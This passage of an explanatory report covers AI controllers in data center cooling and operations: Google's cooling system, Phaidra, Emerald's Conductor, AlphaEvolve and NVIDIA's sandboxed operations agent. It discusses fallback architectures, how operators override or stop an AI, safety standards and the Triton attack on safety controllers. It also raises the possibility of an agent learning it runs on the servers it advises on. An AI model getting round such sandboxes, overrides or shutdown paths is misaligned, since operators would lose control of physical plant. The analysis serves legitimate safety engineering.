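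The London cluster drew about 130 kilowatts, less than a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin machines draws. Both trials ran a mix of jobs with different priorities. A training run that fills an entire cluster would give Conductor fewer options, because slowing some of the GPUs makes the rest wait for them. The results are good evidence that the method works on small, mixed clusters, but weaker evidence that it works at the largest training sites. Emerald employees wrote the two papers with a smaller number of people from its partners.

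In a third demonstration, the team moved 10% of live inference traffic from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois while Virginia's grid was under strain. If an AI agent that helps manage a data center were served this way, it could run inside that data center for one request and elsewhere for the next.

People set the tiers before an event, but nobody has to approve the individual power cuts. The processes that apply the cuts run on the servers being slowed, so that part of Conductor is self-hosted. Conductor's simulator predicts how much power jobs will use and how fast they will run. It doesn't represent Conductor's own shutdown, just as a cooling controller doesn't represent its own.

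### A scheduling rule written by language models

Google's Borg software decides which machine in its data centers should run each job. A poor decision can strand resources, for example by leaving most of a machine's processors idle when it has no memory left for another job. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Borg now uses a rule found by AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind (2025) announced that May. Google Cloud puts the benefit at an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

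*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that runs a candidate program and gives it one or more scores. Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, propose changes to the program. Flash produces many ideas quickly, and Pro adds fewer but better ones. The system tries each new program on small, easy tests and gives harder tests only to those that do well. It stores the programs and their scores in a database and uses some of them in the prompts for the next round. It can be worthwhile to spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single candidate.

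The resulting rule is ordinary code that engineers can read, test and remove. Once they install it in Borg, no language model takes part in placing jobs. AlphaEvolve therefore has much less direct control over the machines than Phaidra's agent has over a CDU, although it uses far more capable models.

The main risk is that the evaluation function omits something important. For example, a rule that packs jobs more tightly might leave too little spare capacity for when machines fail. If the evaluation did not simulate failures, the search would still tend to favor that rule. AlphaEvolve can optimize several scores at once, and a language model can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. But people have to identify these qualities first, just as BCOOLER's team had to turn the facility managers' judgments into constraints.

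AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes its code. Google Cloud reports, based on Google's own measurements, that AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels (a small program that runs a specific calculation on the chip) 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 4–5% of the training time. The feedback was small, and it depended on people to choose the problem and adopt the solution.

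Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has since announced that any Google Cloud customer can use AlphaEvolve, so other operators could try it on their own schedulers. Google's *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* reports that AlphaEvolve has also shown potential to stabilize power grids, though only in simulation.

AlphaEvolve best fits the hosting case where a system runs in the operator's wider cloud. Borg probably schedules some of AlphaEvolve's own jobs, though Google has not said whether it does. If so, AlphaEvolve helped write a rule that determines where those jobs run.

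### An agent on the cluster it diagnoses

When a large training run slows down, the cause may be a damaged cable, an overheating chip or a scheduling error, and engineers often have to search several dashboards to find it. Two NVIDIA systems help engineers investigate such problems but leave the repairs to them. The earlier one let them ask questions in plain language, such as which clusters had the most fan failures. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the newer one, Minerva, maps the chips, switches, cables and jobs in a cluster and uses the map to trace a slow job to a faulty component.

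NVIDIA uses the AI Factory Operations Agent on several of its own production clusters (NVIDIA, 2026, *How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations*). A main agent passes engineers' questions to specialist agents for hardware, monitoring data, research, recovering failed jobs, cluster management and Kubernetes, which is the software that starts and restarts programs across the cluster.

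The agents can read data about the chips, network, hardware and job scheduler, search the web, and run code. They suggest a likely cause and a remedy in a chat window, along with the evidence. The summary at the top of NVIDIA's article, written by one of the company's language models, recommends "read-only investigation" to build trust, with engineers reviewing the evidence before they act. But in a diagram in the same article, the process includes running commands to resolve a problem, and another agent can start it in place of an engineer, so the design supports changes to the cluster. NVIDIA does not specify which commands it permits on its own machines, or whether a person approves each one.

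The agents reach the cluster only through tool servers, each of which offers a short list of approved operations. They also run inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining AI agents, which gives each agent a separate sandbox and enforces rules at the system level, where the agent cannot edit them. OpenShell checks which program an action would run, which address it would contact, and the type and path of the request. A site could, for instance, let an agent read from the job scheduler but block requests to cancel jobs.

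The sandbox stops an agent from running a program that nobody has reviewed. It also blocks requests to outside models such as Claude or GPT unless the site's policy allows them. On a cluster with several customers, operators can use it to keep one customer's agent away from the others' data. An agent that meets a restriction may propose a policy change, but NVIDIA leaves the final approval to people.

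These checks limit the types of action an agent can take but do not assess its reasons for taking them. If the policy permits an agent to restart servers, OpenShell will allow a restart based on a wrong diagnosis.

The operations agent is the clearest example of a language model running on the hardware it helps to manage. Its Nemotron models run on site, and Kubernetes hosts the whole application, including the service that answers the models' requests. To the extent that the agent can issue commands as well as give advice, it is a self-hosted controller. A fault that stops Kubernetes would also stop the agent, just when engineers need a diagnosis, unless they keep a copy elsewhere. The agent may also have to advise on the servers that run its own models, and a language model with access to the cluster's job records could work out that it runs on them. NVIDIA has reported no case of the agent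 acting on such information.

The operations agent has no published role in cooling. NVIDIA (2026) says its separate Mission Control product connects a cluster's software to the building management system, including for coolant leaks.

The four systems differ most in how closely people supervise individual actions:

| System | What it controls | Who approves actions | Where it runs | What is not public |
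|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phaidra's cooling agent | CDU setpoints | Nobody approves each setpoint | Undisclosed | The host computers, limits on live learning and full test results |
| Emerald's Conductor | GPU power limits; pausing and resizing of jobs | People set job tiers in advance; grid requests then trigger automatic cuts | Partly on the servers it controls (self-hosted) | The location of the central program; any results from very large clusters |
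| AlphaEvolve | Nothing directly; it wrote a rule that Borg uses to place jobs | Google's staff, before installing the code | Google's wider cloud | Whether Borg applies the rule to AlphaEvolve's own jobs |
| NVIDIA's operations agent | Mostly diagnosis, with some ability to run commands | Engineers review the evidence; approval of each command is unclear | On the clusters it diagnoses (self-hosted) | The commands NVIDIA permits on its own clusters |

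## Constraints, local checks and operator override

When nobody approves each command, software has to catch the bad ones. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the main public example, a system that took direct control of cooling at several Google data centers. Google's operators had told the developers that applying the earlier system's recommendations by hand took too much effort.

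The new system runs in Google's cloud. Every five minutes, it reads a data center's sensors and, like BCOOLER, selects the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfy its safety constraints. The data center's own control system then checks these commands and carries them out. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- uncertainty estimation, which removes actions that the AI has low confidence in
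- two-layer verification, in which the AI and the local control system check each command against separate constraints
- constant communication between the cloud and the plant
- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation
- smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes
- fixed rules on site, as a backup whenever AI control ends
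- human override, which takes precedence over any AI action

Google also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability. This should also make the AI's predictions more accurate, because the plant stays near conditions that are common in the training data. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

At launch, the plants used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control, and the improvement grew to around 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute this growth to additional training data, which increased from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But they compared the plants' performance with past performance and described no correction for weather or load, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. They also gave no thresholds for the eight mechanisms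 and no count of failovers or violations. Their account is therefore good evidence of how Google designed the system, but not of how often each mechanism worked.

### From the controller to the equipment

Suppose a controller like Google's evaluates a command to raise the chilled-water setpoint from 8°C to 10°C and switch off one of three pumps. The command has to pass several safeguards.

Google's system first calculates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low scores. Like BCOOLER's filter, this confidence filter fails when the model of the plant is confident but wrong. If scale has built up in a heat exchanger since the last training run, the networks may still predict that water at 10°C will be cold enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) points out that a safety guarantee derived from a model is no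 longer valid once the real system departs significantly from that model.

The AI also checks the command against a list of constraints the data center's operators have defined. This check can miss a harmful command if the operators left out a constraint. Suppose the pump is the only one on battery power. Switching it off would break no temperature or pressure limit and would do no harm until the next power cut.

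Operators know many such things that they have never written down. Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) warns that operators sometimes change their control strategy by hand, based on experience, and that someone has to tell the AI's developers about any undocumented limits. Phaidra's software returns control to the site when it detects a badly configured constraint. It could plausibly detect a minimum set above a maximum, but it can't detect a rule that only an operator knows. BCOOLER's team was still correcting constraints during live tests.

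Once the command reaches the data center, the local control system checks it against its own list of limits. This can stop a bad command even if the cloud software has a bug or an outdated constraint list. But if the same operators wrote both lists, they may have left the battery-powered pump out of both.

The two checks may also rely on the same sensor. If a supply-water sensor reads 2°C too low, the AI and the local system will both treat 12°C water as 10°C water. Phaidra looks for outliers, old data and sensor drift, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend "reasonableness checks" on incoming values. These would catch a reading of 80°C more easily than one of 10°C, because 10°C is plausible. A separate sensor that the controller doesn't use would provide better protection.

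Duplicate software has a similar problem, because identical copies contain identical faults. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, shared faults are the main way for several systems to fail together in the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, and the established defense is to use different designs. Industrial safety standards set rules for this kind of independence.

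A communication timer detects when commands stop arriving. In a typical design, each message from the controller resets a timer on site, and the fixed rules take over if the timer runs out. Phaidra monitors the connection with a "heartbeat", a signal sent at regular intervals, and switches to local control if the connection fails. A short timer will cause unnecessary handovers whenever the network falters, but a long one could leave the 10°C setpoint in place while the servers' load rises.

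Even a well-chosen timer detects only that commands have stopped arriving. If the sensor feed freezes while the controller keeps running, the controller may still send commands on time but base them on old readings. The site therefore needs to check the age of the data as well as the connection.

### When a simpler controller takes over

Google's arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s for controllers too complex to verify fully. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the standard version, in which an advanced controller normally runs the plant and a decision module monitors it and can switch to a simple baseline controller. Engineers certify the module and the baseline in advance.

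Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because nobody has to prove that the neural network is safe. Engineers can also retrain the network without verifying the simpler parts again, as long as the plant and its limits stay the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Simplex because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its designers anticipated.

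The decision module has to act before the plant reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't crashed, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A simple version of the rule for cooling would be to switch when

T + r·d ≥ T_max

where T is the water temperature, r is how fast it is rising, d is how long the fallback needs to take effect, and T_max is the limit. Suppose that the limit is 30°C, the water is warming by 0.5°C per minute, and the fixed rules need six minutes to start another chiller. The switch has to happen by 27°C. If the module waited until 29°C, the water would reach 32°C before the chiller helped.

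Aircraft provide some of the best evidence that this approach can work. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the plane dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In that case the complex controller was a person. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on neural networks controlling a small rover and a pendulum that must stay balanced, and found that the backup prevented faults caused by the networks.

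A cooling plant's fixed rules are a weaker baseline than Simplex requires. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) treats them as reliable because operators have used them successfully for many years. But most of that experience comes from plants that the rules were running. A learned controller may leave the plant with warmer water or fewer chillers running than the rules ever would, and years of normal operation don't show that the rules can recover from those conditions. In BCOOLER's tests, the fixed rules broke limits on future sensor readings about as often as the AI did.

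In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. The checks still need an accurate model of how the controlled system will respond, which is easier to obtain for an aircraft than for an aging chiller plant.

The fixed rules used as a fallback can also become outdated. Over a year of AI control, the operator might replace a chiller, add liquid-cooled racks and recalibrate several sensors. If nobody updates the rules to match, they will no longer suit the plant, and the error may go unnoticed until an emergency. BCOOLER's test design happened to guard against this because it returned the plant to the fixed rules every other day. Operators who rarely run the plant themselves may also lose skill through lack of practice.

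Automatic handovers also tend to happen at bad moments, since the trigger is often a sign of trouble. A power disturbance could cut the network connection and stop some chillers at the same time, so the fixed rules would take over a plant that was already warming. Google's smooth transfer should prevent a sudden jump in settings, but a gradual transfer also leaves a harmful setpoint in place for longer.

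Some actions are usually safe but dangerous at certain times. The F-16 system must not begin a recovery during landing or aerial refueling, and Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate "interlock monitor" for such conditions. A cooling plant might need a similar rule to prevent a handover from restarting a pump while a technician is working on it.

If the AI resumes control as soon as the temperature falls below the switching point, the plant may alternate rapidly between controllers, which wears out equipment and can make the temperature unstable. Designers can set a lower temperature for the return, or require a person to approve the return. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the baseline controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently after a switch. The paper's version retrains the neural controller and allows it to resume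 control.

If a monitor triggers too many handovers, operators may ignore or disable it. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Data center staff could react the same way to a monitor that kept interrupting the AI for no good reason.

### Correcting an unsafe command

A controller's software can also correct an unsafe command instead of rejecting it. Action projection replaces the command with the nearest safe one:

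a_safe = argmin ‖a′ − a‖, over all a′ in A_safe

Here a is the proposed command, A_safe is the set of commands that satisfy the constraints, and ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between two commands.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a fast way to calculate this, with data-center cooling as one of their motivating examples. They assume that a command's effect on a sensor is approximately linear:

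predicted reading = c + g·a

where c is the current reading and g lists how strongly each part of the command affects it. A neural network estimates g from the state of the plant. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the corrected command is

a_safe = a − λg, where λ = (c + g·a − C) ÷ (g·g)

For an invented example, let a₁ be a cut in fan speed, in steps of 10 percentage points, and a₂ a rise in the water setpoint, in degrees. The air entering the servers is at 25°C and must not exceed 27°C. Each step of a₁ warms the air by 2°C and each degree of a₂ warms it by 1°C, so g = (2, 1).

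The controller proposes a = (2, 1), which would cut the fan speed by 20 points and raise the setpoint by 1°C. The predicted temperature is 25 + 4 + 1 = 30°C, which is 3°C too high. Since g·g = 5, λ is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the corrected command is (2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). This command slows the fans by 8 points, raises the setpoint by 0.4°C, and gives a predicted temperature of 27°C.

The correction leaves no margin for error. If each step of fan speed really warmed the air by 3°C, the corrected command would bring it to 27.8°C. Designers can add a margin by setting C below the true limit. The formula also assumes that a command breaks no more than one limit at a time. In a cooling plant, a correction that fixed the temperature could push the water pressure out of range, and sometimes no command will satisfy every limit.

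Dalal and colleagues report no constraint violations while their system learned, but they tested it on simulated objects that had to keep away from boundaries, not on a cooling plant. Ullah and colleagues cite data-center research in which training the controller to imitate existing behavior and correcting its actions after it chose them together reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to the reward did.

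The nearest safe command is not necessarily the most efficient one. In the example, cutting fan speed by 10 points and leaving the setpoint alone would also give 27°C and might save more energy. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) warns that large corrections during training can also slow a controller's learning or stop it from settling on a policy.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with a digital twin, a detailed simulation calibrated with data from the real plant. Its software tries several candidate actions in the twin, corrects any that would be unsafe and selects the best. An engineer can then approve the action, change it or choose a more conservative policy.

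Their best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules, while keeping the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C. But the team tested it on the same digital twin they had used for training. If the twin leaves out a hot spot, both the policy and the safety check will miss it. The twin's predictions of total cooling power were also off by an average of 1.86%, almost half the saving. Some of that error may cancel when two simulated policies are compared, but only a test on the real plant could confirm the result.

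### Giving the controller authority in stages

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment built from the digital twin of Frontier's cooling system. The paper proposes moving a controller from simulation to a small physical test system, then to shadow mode, and finally to limited, supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant.

Engineers can simulate pump failures and heat waves without risking any servers. They can then use test hardware to find problems that the simulator left out, such as a sticking valve. In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live data from the real plant and records what it would do, while the existing controller stays in charge. Engineers can compare the two sets of commands and investigate large differences. If the learned controller repeatedly records a command to switch off a pump that the existing rules always leave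 on, it may be missing a constraint.

Shadow mode doesn't show what the learned controller's commands would do, because the plant responds only to the existing controller. Predictions about untried settings therefore stay untested. A controller could behave sensibly in shadow mode for months and then, once given control, gradually move the plant into conditions that the recorded data doesn't cover.

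Giving the AI control of only part of the plant lets engineers see its real effects while limiting the damage it can do. The operator of the two server rooms in China handed over the air units a few at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against full deployment until engineers have tested both the monitoring and the return to the previous controller. The best time to test that return is probably while the AI controls only part of the plant, because the rest of the equipment can compensate if something goes wrong.

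Phaidra says customers can loosen the limits on its AI as they become more comfortable with it. But comfort is a poor guide to the risk of rare failures. Six uneventful months of mild weather, for example, would not justify looser limits during a heat wave.

### Overriding, leaving AI mode and stopping the AI

An operator's authority to step in is useful only if they can tell when to use it. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the American Midwest, Google's AI changed a plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. On closer examination, the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. Overriding it would have wasted energy, but an operator who learned from such cases to trust every strange command might let a harmful one through.

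Explanations from a language model may not solve this problem. Naug and colleagues had a small model, Qwen 3-8B, explain a cooling controller's actions. In one explanation, the model described the cabinets as colder than their targets, one of them by 13.6°C, but recommended running the cooling tower harder, partly to "reduce unnecessary overcooling". An operator who followed this advice would have made the cabinets even colder. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a fluent explanation can still be wrong about why a controller acted.

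Operators can intervene in three ways, and the differences matter in an emergency. The first is to override an action, for example by setting the chilled water back to 8°C. The AI still controls everything else, and at its next step it may propose 10°C again or change other settings to compensate, so the operator's setting must stay locked.

Operators can leave AI mode, which returns the whole plant to the fixed rules. Google's operators can do this at any time. The AI may still read sensors and calculate commands in the cloud, but the plant no longer carries them out, much as in shadow mode.

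Operators can also stop the AI software. If they do this before leaving AI mode, the last setpoints may stay in force until the communication timer runs out. It is usually safer to leave AI mode first, confirm that the fixed rules have control and then stop the software. Phaidra describes its "kill switch" as a way for people to take control of the plant, so using it may not stop the software.

Leaving AI mode is normally enough to stop a narrow cooling controller, because it can act only through commands that the local system now ignores. It also has no model of its own shutdown. A language-model agent that can also restart servers or run code would keep those abilities after losing control of the cooling, so operators would have to revoke its other access or stop it separately.

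## What industrial safety standards require

Chemical plants and refineries have relied for decades on automatic controllers whose mistakes could kill people. Their safety standards allow almost any controller to run a plant, as long as separate equipment can make the plant safe when the controller fails. The main standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas.

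IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or of damage to health, property or the environment. A safety function guards against one specific hazardous event by bringing equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on these functions working correctly.

Slides from an event held by ISA (2024), an association of automation engineers, illustrate this with a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, a programmable safety controller compares it with a limit, and a shutdown valve closes if the pressure is too high. The function fails if any of these parts fails.

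The vessel's safe state is a closed valve, and a spring can close it even if the power is out. A liquid-cooled rack is more complicated because its servers must be off while coolant keeps flowing until they have cooled. Switching off a pump that is running dry protects the pump, but the chips it was cooling may start to throttle within 23 seconds, as they did in the test by Alkharabsheh and colleagues. The trip that protects the pump can therefore cause overheating that another trip has to handle.

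### Safety integrity levels

Engineers estimate how often a hazardous event would happen without the safety function and how bad it would be. From this they give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 61508 attaches a range of failure rates to each level:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
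|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Most trips sit idle until something goes wrong, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. For a single device, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly

PFD = λ·T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. Suppose that a trip develops such a fault once in 50 years on average and that staff test it every year. Its PFD is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands. If staff test it only every three years, the PFD rises to 0.03.

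This arithmetic suits random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks, but not systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the design, software or procedures and recur whenever the same conditions do. To limit systematic failures, IEC 61508 requires stricter methods of specification, design and testing at higher SILs. A neural network's errors are mostly systematic, and its developers usually have no complete specification to check it against, so it is difficult to show that the network meets a SIL.

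The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" above SIL 1. The entry is in a table of software design techniques and covers safety software that uses AI to handle faults while it runs. A developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the safety assessor. Engineers often summarize the entry more broadly, as advice against AI above SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from Analog Devices, does this and adds that the standard is neutral about AI at SIL 1.

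Either way, the entry applies only to software that performs a safety function. It doesn't restrict BCOOLER or Phaidra's agent, which do ordinary control, but the standards do limit how much a safety analysis may rely on either system.

### Why protection has to be separate

A data center's BMS, with or without a learned controller choosing its setpoints, corresponds to what IEC 61511 calls the basic process control system. Unless such a system itself meets the safety standard, an analysis may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less often than that, a learned controller would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure, whereas the trial in China lasted 2,000 hours.

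An ordinary control system can also act as a layer of protection, for instance when a building management system rejects an unsafe setpoint. Under IEC 61511, analysts can assume that such a layer reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. In a formal analysis, they could therefore credit the software checks on Google's cooling controller with only a small reduction in risk, however well the checks work in practice.

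In a layer-of-protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous demand by the probability that each independent layer fails to stop it. Suppose that a learned controller lets the coolant get dangerously hot once a year, and that the trip that should then shut down the servers fails once in 100 demands:

1 demand per year × 0.01 = 0.01 events per year

The servers would overheat about once a century. If the owner would accept overheating only once in 1,000 years, a second independent layer of protection that fails one time in ten would be enough.

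The controller affects this result only by changing how often the trip is needed. If the fixed rules let the coolant get too hot once in ten years, and the learned controller does so every year because it runs closer to the limits, the risk is ten times higher, even though the trip is unchanged and its SIL certificate is still valid.

### When the layers share a part

The multiplication works only if the trip is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. Suppose that the controller and the trip read the same temperature sensor, and that one in ten of the dangerous demands happens because this sensor reads too low. In those cases the trip receives a normal reading and does nothing:

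0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 events per year

The servers now overheat about once every nine years. A better trip would barely help, because even with a perfect one they would overheat about once every ten years. IEC 61511 does not allow control and protection to share a device whose failure could both create the need for a safety function and disable that function, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

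A shared network causes a similar problem. If the trip's logic sends its stop command over the network that carries the controller's setpoints, a failed network switch could leave a bad setpoint in place and block the stop command. If network faults cause 2% of the dangerous demands, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03 events per year. Designers can avoid this with a trip that operates when it loses its signal, but then every network fault shuts down the servers.

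Adding a second sensor helps less than it appears to. Two sensors can fail together if they come from the same bad batch, or if a technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument. Engineers call this common-cause failure and often model it with a factor β, the share of one device's failures that also disable the other. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that typically puts β at 1–10% for sensors. Take two sensors that each miss one demand in 100. If their failures were independent, they would both miss 0.01² = 0.0001 of demands. With β at 5%, the figure is

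0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

which is six times higher.

### Equipment and people

An overheated server normally slows down and then switches itself off, which costs the owner money but injures nobody. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, says that functional safety focuses on injury, health and the environment, and only "in some cases" on damage to equipment. (India adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024.) Much data center cooling protects equipment and uptime, not people, so safety integrity level (SIL) requirements often do not apply to it. Owners can use the same methods to protect expensive hardware, but an outside assessor may never check the result.

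Other parts of a data center do concern life safety:

- fire detection and suppression, including systems that flood a room with gas that can suffocate anyone inside
- battery rooms, where lithium-ion cells can catch fire and lead-acid cells can give off explosive hydrogen
- switchgear, which can kill a technician if a circuit becomes live during maintenance
- chillers that contain toxic or flammable refrigerants
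- smoke control and the release of locked doors in an emergency
- cooling towers, whose mist can carry *Legionella* bacteria to people nearby

Some learned controllers already run cooling towers, where *Legionella* can grow if the water is warm or stagnant. A controller that ran the towers warmer, or left one idle for weeks, could increase the danger to the public without breaking any limit on energy or server temperature. BCOOLER tended to run the tower water colder to save energy, which would if anything slow the bacteria, but only by coincidence. Operators control *Legionella* mainly by treating the water, not with a safety trip, and the people who treat it may never meet those who write the controller's constraints.

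A controller that minimizes fan energy should not be able to slow the fans that clear hydrogen from a battery room, so someone has to identify those fans.

### Guidance written for AI

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Cooling plants usually have the last arrangement. The report gives an example scheme for classifying AI by its use. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at Level B it only helps people develop that system. At Level C, it is outside the safety functions but can affect them indirectly, for example by changing how often they have to act. At Level D, segregation and limits on its behavior prevent it from affecting them.

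A second scale classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards are enough for it. They are enough for Class I, but for Class II developers also need extra methods. For Class III, no known method can show that the risk is low enough. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition places deep learning models mostly in Classes II and III, while the ordinary software libraries they run on can be in Class I.

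A learned controller backed by separate trips seems to belong at Level C, since its mistakes determine how often the trips have to act. The classification table allows AI at Levels A to C to learn only during development, and allows learning during operation only at Level D. BCOOLER and Phaidra's agent both learn during operation. An operator who followed the table would have to freeze such a controller between safety reviews or show that it could not affect the trips. Showing this would be difficult for a controller that decides how close the plant runs to its limits.

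TR 5469 gives a good reason for this caution. Continued learning makes earlier tests out of date, and it can also make a model worse at handling rare conditions, because the model mostly sees common ones. But a frozen controller becomes less accurate as the plant ages. The table is only an example, and TR 5469 sets no requirements of its own.

The requirements are supposed to come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a three-part technical specification. Part 1, which will contain them, entered the work program in May 2024. Part 2 is for guidance and Part 3 is for worked examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, with further stages to go before publication.

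Security agencies have produced more direct advice. Nine of them, from seven countries, wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document counts building management and fire control systems as OT, so it applies to data centers that are part of critical infrastructure. It advises owners to

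- make sure that every process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when it should
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop
- add ways to bypass or replace the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures
- keep large language models out of safety decisions, for which they "almost certainly should not be used"

Google's cooling system fits the first of these well. The second is a problem for controllers like Phaidra's, which act too quickly for a person to approve each command. CISA and its partners ask owners to limit unsupervised control rather than avoid it. They suggest when a person must step in, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading, but they don't set a number or a test for how much unsupervised control is too much.

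The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. Google's 2016 system could have worked this way because people entered its recommendations by hand. A cloud controller that sends its own setpoints needs a route into the plant, so it can't follow this design. Energy savings figures don't include this drawback of moving from advice to direct control.

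In their voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners acknowledge that standards for AI in operational technology (OT) are lacking, because current technical standards mostly suit AI in IT systems. They also warn that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Security zones and the Triton attack

Layer-of-protection calculations assume that failures are accidental. An attacker who can reach both the controller and the safety trip can create a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it at the same time, so multiplying the two systems' failure rates doesn't give a useful estimate of the risk.

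In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved from the IT network to an engineering workstation, and from there put malware, now known as Triton, on Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. These controllers have a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the programming position. That August, a check found that the code on a controller's redundant processors no longer matched, and the safety system shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the malware. The security company FireEye, which described the attack that December, judged that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

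IEC 62443, a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems, is meant to make such an attack harder. It requires owners to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to control the connections between zones, called conduits. Owners assign each zone a target security level, from Level 1, which guards against casual or accidental misuse, to Level 4, which guards against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Safety equipment goes in its own zone unless the owner cannot separate it from other equipment, in which case the whole combined zone counts as safety-related.

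In a data center, putting a safety trip on the same network as a learned controller could bring the controller and any link to its vendor's cloud into the safety zone. Moving the trip to separate wiring would probably be cheaper than securing all of that.

Triton also shows the value of protection that no network message can change. If the physical key switch on the controllers had been set to "run", the attackers could not have reprogrammed them from the workstation. The switch would also stop an AI agent with access to that workstation from reprogramming them, whether the agent was acting in error or had been hijacked. This risk is lower for a narrow cooling controller that can only send setpoints than for an operations agent that can run code.

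### The EU AI Act

Standards and agency guidance become binding mainly through laws and contracts, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud and data center services. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, among others.

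These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws. Most systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private company that installs a cooling controller in 2026 might therefore never have to comply, depending on whether regulators treat years of retraining as a design change.

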